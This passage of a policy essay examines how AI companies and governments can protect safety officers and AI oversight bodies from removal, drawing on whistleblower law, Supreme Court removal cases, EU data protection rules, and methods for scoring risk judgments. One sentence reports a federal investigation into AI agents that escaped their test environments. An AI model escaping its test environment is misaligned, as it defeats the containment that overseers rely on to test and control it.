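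The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

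SB 53's list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni and Korbak for talking too freely to METR, as they allege, the law would probably not have protected those conversations. It could still protect concerns they raised with their managers.

Suppose a safety officer delays a release for three months. If she writes to her superior that the model could cause a catastrophe, her memo is a disclosure, and he may not dismiss her for writing it. But her decision to withhold approval is not a disclosure. If she sues and shows that the memo contributed to her dismissal, the company can still win by proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

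The company might argue that the delay itself was such a reason. Oddly, a superior who had openly complained about the delay for weeks would then have a better defense than one who had kept quiet. A court might refuse to separate the delay from the warning that explained it, but an officer can't count on that when she decides whether to approve a model.

A safety officer may block a model because nobody understands its behavior yet. That can be a good reason for a delay even without evidence of a specific danger, and many of the most useful delays are probably of this kind.

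European law has a similar limit. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, but a release can be dangerous without breaching it. For those it covers, the protection is strong. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists the absence of retaliation as another sign of a healthy risk culture, but only for people who give information about risks to the authorities or publish it. It mentions demotion, negative evaluations and hostile work environments as well as dismissal.

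The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would let dismissed employees seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would cover warnings about substantial and specific dangers even if the company had broken no law. Like SB 53, it would protect employees' disclosures.

Companies have added some protections. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and in 2026 gave employees an informal way to ask about possible breaches of its safety rules. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. This helps employees who think the officer is too lenient, but it doesn't protect an officer whose superior thinks she is too strict.

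A law could protect a safety officer's decisions as well as her reports. It might forbid a company from dismissing her for refusing, in good faith, to approve a release. It would be hard to decide when an honest refusal is so unreasonable that the company should still be free to dismiss her.

### Getting around a consent rule

Suppose an AI company adopts the investment funds' rule, and its chief executive then decides that the safety officer is too cautious. He doesn't expect the independent directors to approve her removal, so he looks for another way to get the model released.

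A company can narrow a safety officer's role by reorganizing, without removing the officer. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed at OpenAI in a narrower role.

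There is no evidence that OpenAI made this change to get rid of Scandinaro. TNW suggests a good reason for it: risk specialists may be more useful when they sit next to the engineers. OpenAI also slowed work on its next model in August because of the model's hacking abilities, so it could still act cautiously under the new structure. But a chief executive who did want to sideline a safety officer could make the same change and give the same explanation.

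Whether a consent rule would cover this depends on its wording. A rule about dismissal would not, because nobody lost a job. The funds' rule might, since it applies when an officer is removed from her responsibilities. Basel's wording would cover it most clearly, because it includes "other changes" to the position. Germany's just-cause rule stopped Leistritz from using a restructuring to end its officer's employment, but a rule that strict could also stop an AI company from improving how it organizes safety work.

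A chief executive could cut a safety officer's resources without dismissing her. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman replied that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. Because Leike resigned, a rule requiring consent for dismissal would not have applied to him.

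A shortage of computing power can pressure a safety officer to approve a release before testing is finished. Suppose she needs 1,000 chips for four weeks to test a model, but the chief executive gives her only 250. The tests would then take 16 weeks, so she would have to either delay the release by 12 weeks and take the blame, or approve it with a quarter of the tests done. The board could prevent this by approving her budget, as the Basel principles recommend, but the budget would have to guarantee chips as well as money, and managers could still deliver the chips late.

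A chief executive who needs consent to remove a safety officer could instead wait for her term to end. If she serves a one-year term, as members of OpenAI's advisory group do, he can then appoint someone else without anyone's consent. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat a refusal to renew her term as a removal, or give her a single longer term. Turnover may be high enough that he doesn't have to wait long. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that five senior employees had joined Altman and other directors on OpenAI's original safety committee less than a year earlier, and only two of the five still held the same or similar jobs. *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that the company was advertising for a head of preparedness in December 2025. OpenAI reorganized the preparedness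 team the following summer.

He could investigate her for mishandling information. She may then lose access to the test results she needs, and the investigation can last until the release is over. But the company must be able to act quickly if she really is leaking secrets. As with the suspensions discussed earlier, her existing holds on releases would have to stay in force, and he could be required to tell the independent directors the same day.

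A chief executive who can overrule the safety officer needs none of these methods, and OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisory group. Protection from dismissal is much more useful to an officer whose approval the company needs. An officer who only gives advice may benefit more from a right to take her objections straight to the board before the release.

Requiring the board's consent makes it harder for a chief executive to remove a safety officer quietly, even if the board always sides with him. He has to tell the directors why he wants her gone, and they can't easily claim later that they knew nothing about the dispute. Directors who might have to answer for an accident also have some reason to ask the officer for her side.

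The rules for funds and banks also have the limitation of protecting only the person at the top. Aschenbrenner, Balesni, Korbak and Wang were researchers, so a rule about the head of safety would have covered none of them. A safety officer depends on such people to find the problems that justify a delay, and if they are afraid to report bad results, she may never learn that she should have blocked a release. A board can't vote on every dismissal in a team of 100, but the company could require the safety officer's consent before anyone dismissed a member of her staff, with an appeal to the independent directors if she refused. She might sometimes protect a careless ally, but her superior could no longer keep her in office while dismissing the people who tell her what the tests found.

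## Removal rules for public AI oversight bodies

Congress has much less freedom to set removal rules for federal regulators than an AI company has for its own safety officer. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise executive power for him. That rule would probably cover a federal AI regulator with real authority over companies.

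### From Myers to Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but its only rule for removing them is impeachment. The question of removal came up in 1789, when the first Congress created a Department of Foreign Affairs. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Slaughter*, the draft bill made the department's secretary removable by the president. The House deleted those words because they might have implied that Congress was granting the power, and substituted a clause that assumed the president already had it. Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789.

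The Court relied on it in *Myers* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required, and Myers had sued for his lost pay. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, rejected the claim. He reasoned that a president can't carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

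Nine years later, in Humphrey's case, the Court unanimously made an exception for the trade commission, on the theory that it held no executive power. The Court reasoned that the commission aided Congress by investigating topics for it and aided courts by recommending antitrust remedies, and called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Within weeks, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to take advantage of the ruling. Congress later created dozens of similar commissions.

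Later rulings weakened the exception. The Court decided in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is an executive job, and in 1983 that an agency uses executive power when it regulates private conduct under authority from Congress. By 1988 it accepted that even the trade commission had held some executive power in 1935. In 2010 it struck down the accounting board's double protection, under which the SEC could remove board members only for cause and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single head of a consumer finance agency.

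In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the exception by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the trade commission writes rules that bind companies, decides cases against them in its own hearings, and sues them in federal court. He treated all three as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. The ruling directly covers only the trade commission, but it "almost certainly" also invalidates the protection for members of the federal energy and consumer product commissions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026).

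### What the Court left open

In a separate decision the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. It also postponed the question of specialist courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. That may leave room for an AI tribunal whose judges have removal protection, although a tribunal can act only when someone brings it a case.

The majority did not explicitly address inferior officers, who work under a superior such as a department head. In 1886 and 1988, the Court let Congress restrict the removal of some of these officers. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on those precedents. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for rules protecting ordinary civil servants.

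In another passage, Roberts accepted that some public bodies may have no executive power. He cited an older distinction between suing people and work "of an investigative and informative nature", which may just help Congress do its job. Justice Thomas declined to join that part, but it still had five votes. An office that tests AI models and reports what it finds might count as such a body, provided it can't order companies to do anything.

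### The dissenters' objections

Justice Sotomayor argued for the three dissenters that the Constitution leaves limits on removal to Congress and the president. In her reading, the House in 1789 debated whether presidents had a removal power at all, not whether Congress could restrict it. *Myers* didn't settle that question either, because the postmaster statute required the Senate's consent and listed no grounds for removal. Roberts replied that if the Constitution gives the president a power, Congress can't limit it, just as it can't limit the pardon power.

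The dissenters' narrow reading of *Myers* is fair. Their argument from Madison's view of the Comptroller of the Treasury is weaker because, as Roberts pointed out, Madison proposed a fixed term during which the president could still remove the comptroller.

Sotomayor also argued that a for-cause rule leaves presidents enough control, since they can dismiss a commissioner who neglects her work. Roberts objected that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department away from the president. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not done so in 90 years, and that the courts could step in if a law stopped a president from doing his constitutional job. That test is vague, but the majority's boundaries are not much clearer.

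Her objection about reliance is more relevant to AI. Congress may have given these agencies such wide powers only because presidents didn't fully control them, and *Slaughter* removed that independence but left the powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, took this problem seriously and noted that Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to take the powers back, because a president would probably veto the attempt. He also worried that, with one president controlling many agencies, a company that had fallen out of favor might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule or a prosecution from another.

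AI companies already deal with officials who hold several of these roles. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Ferguson also helps lead the president's task force for dealing with AI companies. The investigation may be entirely justified, but if Ferguson pursued it further than the president liked, or dropped it too soon, the president could now replace him without giving a reason.

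### What Congress could still build

A five-member federal AI commission that could set testing rules, fine companies and block dangerous releases would hold the kinds of power that Roberts described, so the president could dismiss its members at will. If Congress included a clause allowing removal only for cause, the courts would probably strike out that clause and keep the rest of the law, as they have done with earlier agencies. The president would then control a power over AI releases that Congress had meant to keep partly independent of the president.

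Congress could guard against this by making the power to block releases lapse if the members lose their protection from removal. But then a company could escape regulation by winning a lawsuit against the removal clause.

Dividing the work looks more promising. A small testing office could measure what a model can do and report its findings, while a commission whose members the president can remove decides how to respond. The head of the testing office might keep for-cause protection, either as an inferior officer with limited duties or because her office only investigates and informs. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, she would report that the model behaved in a way she couldn't explain, and the commission would decide whether that justified holding it back. A president who disliked the delay could replace the commissioners but couldn't dismiss her to get a more favorable report.

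This arrangement leaves most choices between competing values to people who answer to voters. The tester would still have some influence over policy, because she would decide which tests to run and which results to emphasize.

The office's legal position is uncertain because a court might decide that it was using executive power if it could force companies to hand over unreleased models. The legally safest version would rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which they would have less reason to do the more they had to hide.

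### Protecting judgment without a removal clause

Congress could put an advisory testing office in its own branch of government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, is set up this way. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Congress can remove the head only by impeachment or by joint resolution on listed grounds, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove in this way may not execute the law. A similar AI office would be well protected from removal and could warn the public about an AI system, but it couldn't stop the system's release.

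Members of an advisory body inside the executive branch are less secure against removal. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes nonbinding recommendations. By statute, its members can be removed only for cause, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board also hears appeals from pilots who lose their licenses, so a court might not treat it as purely advisory.

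Quorum and supermajority rules make dismissals less useful to a president, if Congress words them carefully. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto. If a president dismissed both minority members, the remaining three would not have enough votes to act. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, those three could act on their own.

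That stops a president from taking over the commission but makes it easier for him to shut it down. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of its six members for most major decisions, lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump dismissed one commissioner and others left. A president who wanted less AI regulation might welcome that result, unless companies needed the commission's approval before each release.

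Senate confirmation affects who replaces a dismissed official. It works better for commissions than for agencies with a single head, because the law that lets presidents fill vacancies temporarily generally doesn't cover members of independent commissions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require confirmation for inferior officers too, which could include the head of a testing office. But senators can leave a post empty for months to influence the choice or to weaken the agency. If an official needed the Senate's consent for each new term, as Madison wanted for the comptroller, she would have to please senators as well as the president.

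A duty to publish findings protects the findings more than the official who reports them. Congress could require the testing office to publish its results within 30 days and before any model release, and a court could enforce the deadline. The office could send any dangerous details to congressional committees instead of publishing them. A president could still dismiss the head of the office for an alarming report, but the public would already have it. An official who fears dismissal may soften her conclusions before publication, but she would have less room to do so if the law required her to settle the tests in advance and publish the raw scores.

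Congress could leave less to anyone's judgment by writing the safety thresholds into the law. This would also help answer Gorsuch's complaint that Congress hands agencies open-ended powers. But a threshold that made sense when Congress passed the law might be useless two years later, and amending the law could take longer than that.

States can set removal rules that Congress can't, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not a governor's. California's privacy agency, which regulates some automated decisions, has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the speaker of the Assembly and a Senate committee appoint one each. Each can dismiss its own appointees at will, but none can replace a majority of the board. But Congress can override state AI laws, and a state office may not have access to classified intelligence about the risks.

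Presidents have even less power over private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. A president can't dismiss a private company's staff, though his officials could threaten its license. The greater danger is that a verifier's clients can dismiss it. If an AI company can switch to a more lenient verifier after a bad report, the verifier has much the same reason to please the company as a safety officer who can be fired at will.

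An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their work checked at random. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI verifiers would be harder to check, because there is no equivalent of measuring a chimney's emissions a second time. But a government could still assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

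The United States may be moving toward an oversight body that is less independent of the companies. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let leading AI companies set up their own organization for safety and security standards. If the companies could also dismiss its leaders, the organization would have the weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. If the government appointed the leaders, the constitutional problem could return. Congress called the accounting board a private corporation, but the Supreme Court applied the rules on removal to it because the SEC appointed its members.

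### The bodies that exist

Few public AI oversight bodies have any special protection from removal.

| Body | What it does | How its head or members can lose their posts |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed in 2026 | Tests advanced models, mainly by agreement with companies | The Commerce Department can replace the director. No statute fixes a term or lists grounds. |
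| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models by agreement with companies | Ordinary civil service and employment rules apply. Ministers can reorganize or close the institute. |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission | The Commission can reassign the director, or retire her "in the interests of the service". |
| EU scientific panel | Warns the AI Office about serious risks from general-purpose models | The Commission selects members for renewable two-year terms. |
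| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Enforce most of the act's other rules | National law decides, with an exception for some sensitive uses. |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports of serious AI incidents under SB 53 | The governor can dismiss the director at will. |
| New York's AI office, inside its Department of Financial Services | Will oversee the largest developers under the state's RAISE Act | The governor can dismiss the department's superintendent at will. |

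The US center shows how unstable an unprotected post can be. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and the department renamed it that June. In 2026 Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) describes his exit as an ouster. Chris Fall then took the job and resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation only two weeks earlier.

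The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House has become more involved in running it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months earlier. It also reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House arrangement was informal. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

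A for-cause clause would have prevented little of this. Fall resigned, and an administration can change whom a director's staff report to without dismissing her. A White House official told The Information that the move would fix coordination problems and bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions are made. It might well give the testers more influence. But no rule requires publication, so the public may learn about an alarming result only if the White House wants it to.

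Civil service law limits the grounds for dismissing the center's ordinary employees, so they have had more protection than its directors. But Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that places tens of thousands more federal jobs in a category without that protection.

The president's new Super Intelligence Force is even less independent. Stan reports that it has no budget or authority from Congress and answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its four leaders all hold other government jobs, and the president can dismiss them from those jobs.

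Elected attorneys general, who can sue developers under both the California and New York laws, are probably the state officials best protected from a governor. Voters choose them, so a governor who dislikes a case can't dismiss the person bringing it. But they have to think about the next election, and the studies of elected judges suggest that this pressure can affect decisions.

Britain relies more on convention. Most staff of the AI Security Institute are civil servants, and ministers don't normally dismiss individual civil servants. But the institute has no statute of its own, so ministers can narrow its work without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also has no legal power to make companies submit their models.

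The EU's AI Office has stronger powers behind it because the Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models. But the office is part of the Commission, and the commissioners make the final decisions. EU staff rules make the office's officials hard to dismiss, though their superiors can move them to other work. The commissioners answer to the European Parliament, which can force them all out with a two-thirds vote. This makes the system fairly accountable, but a commissioner who feared a trade dispute could overrule the office's technical experts without removing any of them.

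The scientific panel is meant to provide some independence. Its experts can't have ties to AI developers or take instructions, and they can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission decides whether to investigate an alert and whether the experts get another term.

### The European data protection model

The AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no general rule on who may dismiss their leaders. European data protection law is much stricter. Article 53 of the GDPR allows a government to dismiss a member of its data protection authority only for serious misconduct, or if they no longer meet the conditions for doing the job. Members serve for at least four years, and each authority must have its own staff and a separate budget, which also makes constructive dismissal harder.

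The EU's Court of Justice had already shown why the protection needs to cover reorganizations. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and ended his term almost three years early, arguing that it was free to change its institutions. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in 2014, the Court agreed with that argument but held that Hungary still had to let Jóri finish his term or otherwise respect the rules protecting him. The Court reasoned that the threat of early removal might lead an authority into "prior compliance" with political leaders, which is close to what economists mean by pandering.

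The ruling came more than two years after Jóri left and did not put him back in office. It mainly helped other authorities, because their governments now knew that closing an office would not get around the removal rule. A similar rule for AI would matter because governments have often renamed and reorganized their AI bodies.

The AI Act applies this protection to some of the most sensitive uses of AI. Each country must assign oversight of high-risk systems used in policing, border control and the courts to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions for independence. The companies building the most advanced general-purpose models mostly deal with the AI Office, which has no such protection.

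Strong protection from removal has not always produced strong enforcement. Privacy campaigners have long accused Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, of acting too slowly. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the authority's commissioners. Campaigners objected, though supporters of such appointments can argue that regulators need people who know the industry. Neither this government nor the next can remove her just because it regrets the appointment.

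## What can count as cause when experts disagree about risk

A chief executive who needs cause to dismiss a cautious safety officer will probably argue that the officer is bad at judging risk, and the officer will answer that the two of them disagree about it. How strongly she is protected depends on who decides between these descriptions and how they interpret the permitted grounds for removal.

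### How broadly courts read the grounds

The classic grounds of inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance can be read broadly or narrowly. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, its 1986 case about the head of Congress's audit office, the Supreme Court called these terms "very broad" and thought Congress could use them to punish "any number of actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will". For a similar reason, the Constitutional Convention refused in 1787 to make "maladministration" a ground for impeachment, after James Madison objected that officials would then in effect serve at the Senate's pleasure.

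In *Bowsher*, the majority assumed that Congress would both interpret the grounds for removal and remove the official. Justice White, in dissent, expected courts to check that Congress had held a hearing and had not acted arbitrarily, so he thought the same words gave the official much stronger protection.

A bare "for cause" clause may protect an official even less. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court remarked that such a clause seemed to give the president more removal power than the classic grounds did, and that disobeying an order is generally cause for dismissal. If a chief executive could order his safety officer to approve a release, a clause like that would let him fire her for refusing.

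Sunstein and Vermeule (2021), in *Presidential Review*, compare three readings of the classic grounds for removal. On the narrowest, a president may remove a commissioner for taking a bribe or a six-month vacation, but never for policies he dislikes. On the broadest, he could remove nuclear regulators as inefficient because he thought their safety rules were too weak. Sunstein and Vermeule prefer a middle reading, under which he may remove a commissioner for decisions he reasonably believes are arbitrary, but not for decisions he merely thinks are wrong. They would almost always require a pattern, though they leave some room for removal over a single terrible decision on an unusually important matter. A company could easily argue that releasing its most advanced model is such a matter.

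Manners and Menand (2021), in *The Three Permissions*, read the grounds more narrowly, based on their history. They take inefficiency to mean waste and ineptitude, and the other two grounds to mean failing to carry out official duties faithfully. An officer who studies the evidence carefully and reaches an unpopular conclusion does not meet any of these grounds.

### Trump v. Cook

The most important recent ruling on cause, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), concerned an alleged lie rather than a disputed judgment. According to the ruling, William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, posted a letter on August 20, 2025, alleging that Lisa Cook had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve's board, by claiming two homes at once as her principal residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted that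 she "must resign, now!!!" On August 25, he sent her a letter of dismissal, which said she "may have made false statements" and that he lacked confidence in her integrity. No president had tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor before. Cook denied the allegation and sued.

The government argued that courts could not review a president's finding of cause. If they could, it said, any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence" would qualify as cause, but a policy disagreement alone would not. Cook argued that cause meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, so her conduct before taking office could not count.

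Five justices rejected both positions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could have put the president's decision beyond review but had not done so, which left the courts to interpret "cause". He didn't define it fully, but he set "a substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the charge shows "an unfitness for the place" or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. He reasoned that if any past misstep counted as cause, governors would know it and it would weigh on their votes, which is the economists' worry about pandering.

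The Court then decided the case on procedure. A governor has a fixed term and can be removed only for cause, so the president must tell her the charge and let her answer it before removing her. She must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. She has no right to a trial or a meeting, and an exchange of documents may be enough. A social media post with a link to a news article did not meet that standard.

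The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection because of its history, on the same day that the Federal Trade Commission lost its own in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 answered mostly to private stockholders, since the founders feared that people would not trust a bank that politicians could manipulate. Chief Justice Roberts thought the Federal Reserve continued that tradition, even though it has far more power than those banks had. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

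An AI regulator could not easily use this exception, because nothing like it existed in 1791. Congress probably couldn't put an AI office inside the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the bank regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

The ruling left Trump free to try again. In August 2026 the White House gave Cook three weeks to respond to the allegations, according to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed’s Cook* (2026). In October it set up a "committee of inquiry". ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists the members as Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary, and the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook refused to attend their hearing, scheduled for December 14, according to EconoTimes'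 *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026). Her lawyer called the committee "a façade". In a November 3 letter, the administration had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

### How far apart experts can be

An investigator can at least compare Cook's mortgage papers with the facts, but may have nothing similar to check when two qualified people disagree about releasing a model.

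In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion could bring experts' views closer. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, who spent eight weeks studying and debating each other's arguments. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

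Those forecasts cover most of a century, so they don't show how much experts would disagree about one release. But AI researchers also differ when they judge the same document. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers judge originality and interest as well as correctness, but interpreting test results also takes a lot of judgment.

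A safety officer who estimates a 10% risk of a serious accident and a chief executive who estimates 2% could both be competent. If the executive may treat the officer's estimate as proof of incompetence, she is protected only while she agrees with him. But a rule that barred him from ever questioning her estimates could keep her in office after years of judgments that none of her colleagues would defend.

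Part of the dispute may be about how much risk is acceptable. If two experts both put the risk at 10% and only one of them finds that acceptable, they disagree about values. The board can settle that without removing anyone by writing down how much risk it will accept. It could set the limit absurdly high, but it would have to do so openly. The four solutions below are for the harder dispute, over the estimate itself.

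### Grounds that cover only conduct

A company could forbid removing a safety officer for her judgments about risk and count only misconduct as cause, such as falsifying records, skipping required tests or hiding a financial interest. An investigator can usually establish such misconduct from logs and emails without knowing whether the model was safe.

A rule that limits cause to misconduct or neglect does not cover an officer who is honest and hardworking but nearly always wrong. It also encourages a chief executive who dislikes a delay to search the officer's records for other grounds for removal. Cook, for example, says that Trump's real aim is lower interest rates, which have nothing to do with her mortgages. In the disputed dismissals at OpenAI described earlier, the company also alleged misconduct rather than poor judgment.

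Roberts's two tests would help here because they require a serious charge related to the officer's duties. A company could add a third test by asking whether it has dismissed anyone else for the same thing.

### An exemption for honest judgments

The business judgment rule in corporate law separates judgment from conduct more precisely. Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed that their decision was best for the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence. If the shareholder fails, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise, unless it was irrational.

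In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. The sale price was well above the market price, but the court objected to how the directors had made the decision.

A similar exemption would protect a safety officer who stayed within her remit, considered the evidence, had no hidden interest and honestly believed her own reasons. It would not protect her if she blocked a model to spare the company embarrassment, since that isn't her job. She should write her reasons down at the time, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether she had believed them.

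An important flaw in the comparison is that the business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits but not from removal. Bebchuk explains the rule partly by shareholders' power to replace directors. A safety officer who could not be removed for good-faith judgments would have the directors' freedom without that check, and the company would need another way to deal with an officer who is consistently wrong.

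### Scoring a track record

The forecasting test suggested earlier, in which a safety officer predicts whether outside testers will break particular safeguards, could also supply evidence for removing her. The main difficulty is collecting enough forecasts to tell skill from luck.

Suppose an officer repeatedly forecasts that the testers have a 10% chance of success. They succeed 10% of the time if she is a good judge, but 20% of the time if she is too optimistic. After 100 forecasts, the board could call her a poor judge if the testers had succeeded at least 16 times. It would then catch about 87% of officers who were that optimistic and wrongly condemn about 4% of good ones. With only ten forecasts and a cutoff of three successes, it would catch just 32% of the optimistic officers and wrongly condemn 7% of the good ones.

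Rarer events need many more forecasts. The board would need about 1,000 to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk roughly as reliably.

If the company released a major model every 110 days and collected 30 forecasts on each, it would have 100 forecasts in about a year. But forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.1, those 100 forecasts would be about as informative as 26 independent ones. To have the equivalent of 100 independent forecasts, the board would need about 390, which would take almost four years to collect.

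An officer's forecasts can also be accurate on average and still be useless. If testers break 20 of 100 safeguards, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of failure every time will look perfectly calibrated, although she can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Her score is 0.16. A colleague who forecasts an 80% chance of failure for 20 of the safeguards and 5% for the rest, and is right about how often each group fails, scores 0.07.

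Outsiders should set the questions, because the chief executive could choose ones he expects the officer to get wrong, and the officer could choose easy ones. A long record can show that an officer is careless or badly calibrated, but it probably can't show whether she or the chief executive is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for events before 2030 that would bring its two groups closer together, and expected one of the best it found to close only about 5% of the gap.

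### Review by an outside panel

The last option is to let other experts decide whether an officer's judgment was poor enough to justify removing her. Presidents have used such panels before. *Taft, Frankfurter, and the First Presidential For-Cause Removal* (Bamzai, 2018) describes how a committee of inquiry recommended firing two customs officials for inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance. President Taft dismissed both on his last day in office, in 1913. Trump's committee is also called a committee of inquiry, but all three of its members owe their positions to Trump, who wants Cook removed, so she has little reason to trust them even if they are fair.

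When experts disagree about risk, a removal panel could ask whether any competent expert could defend the officer's decision. If it asks instead whether the officer was correct, it will just add more opinions to the dispute. English courts use a similar test for doctors. Since *Bolam*, a 1957 case, they have not found a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, even if other doctors disagree. In 1997 the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

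The voting rule can greatly affect whether a panel condemns an officer for a decision that some experts would defend. If 70% of qualified experts think a decision was indefensible and 30% would defend it, a majority vote of three randomly chosen experts would condemn the officer about 78% of the time. That is harsher on the minority view than a single expert, who would condemn her 70% of the time. If all three had to agree, they would condemn her 34% of the time. A panel that required unanimity could still remove an officer with very poor judgment. If 95% of experts thought her decisions indefensible, it would condemn her about 86% of the time.

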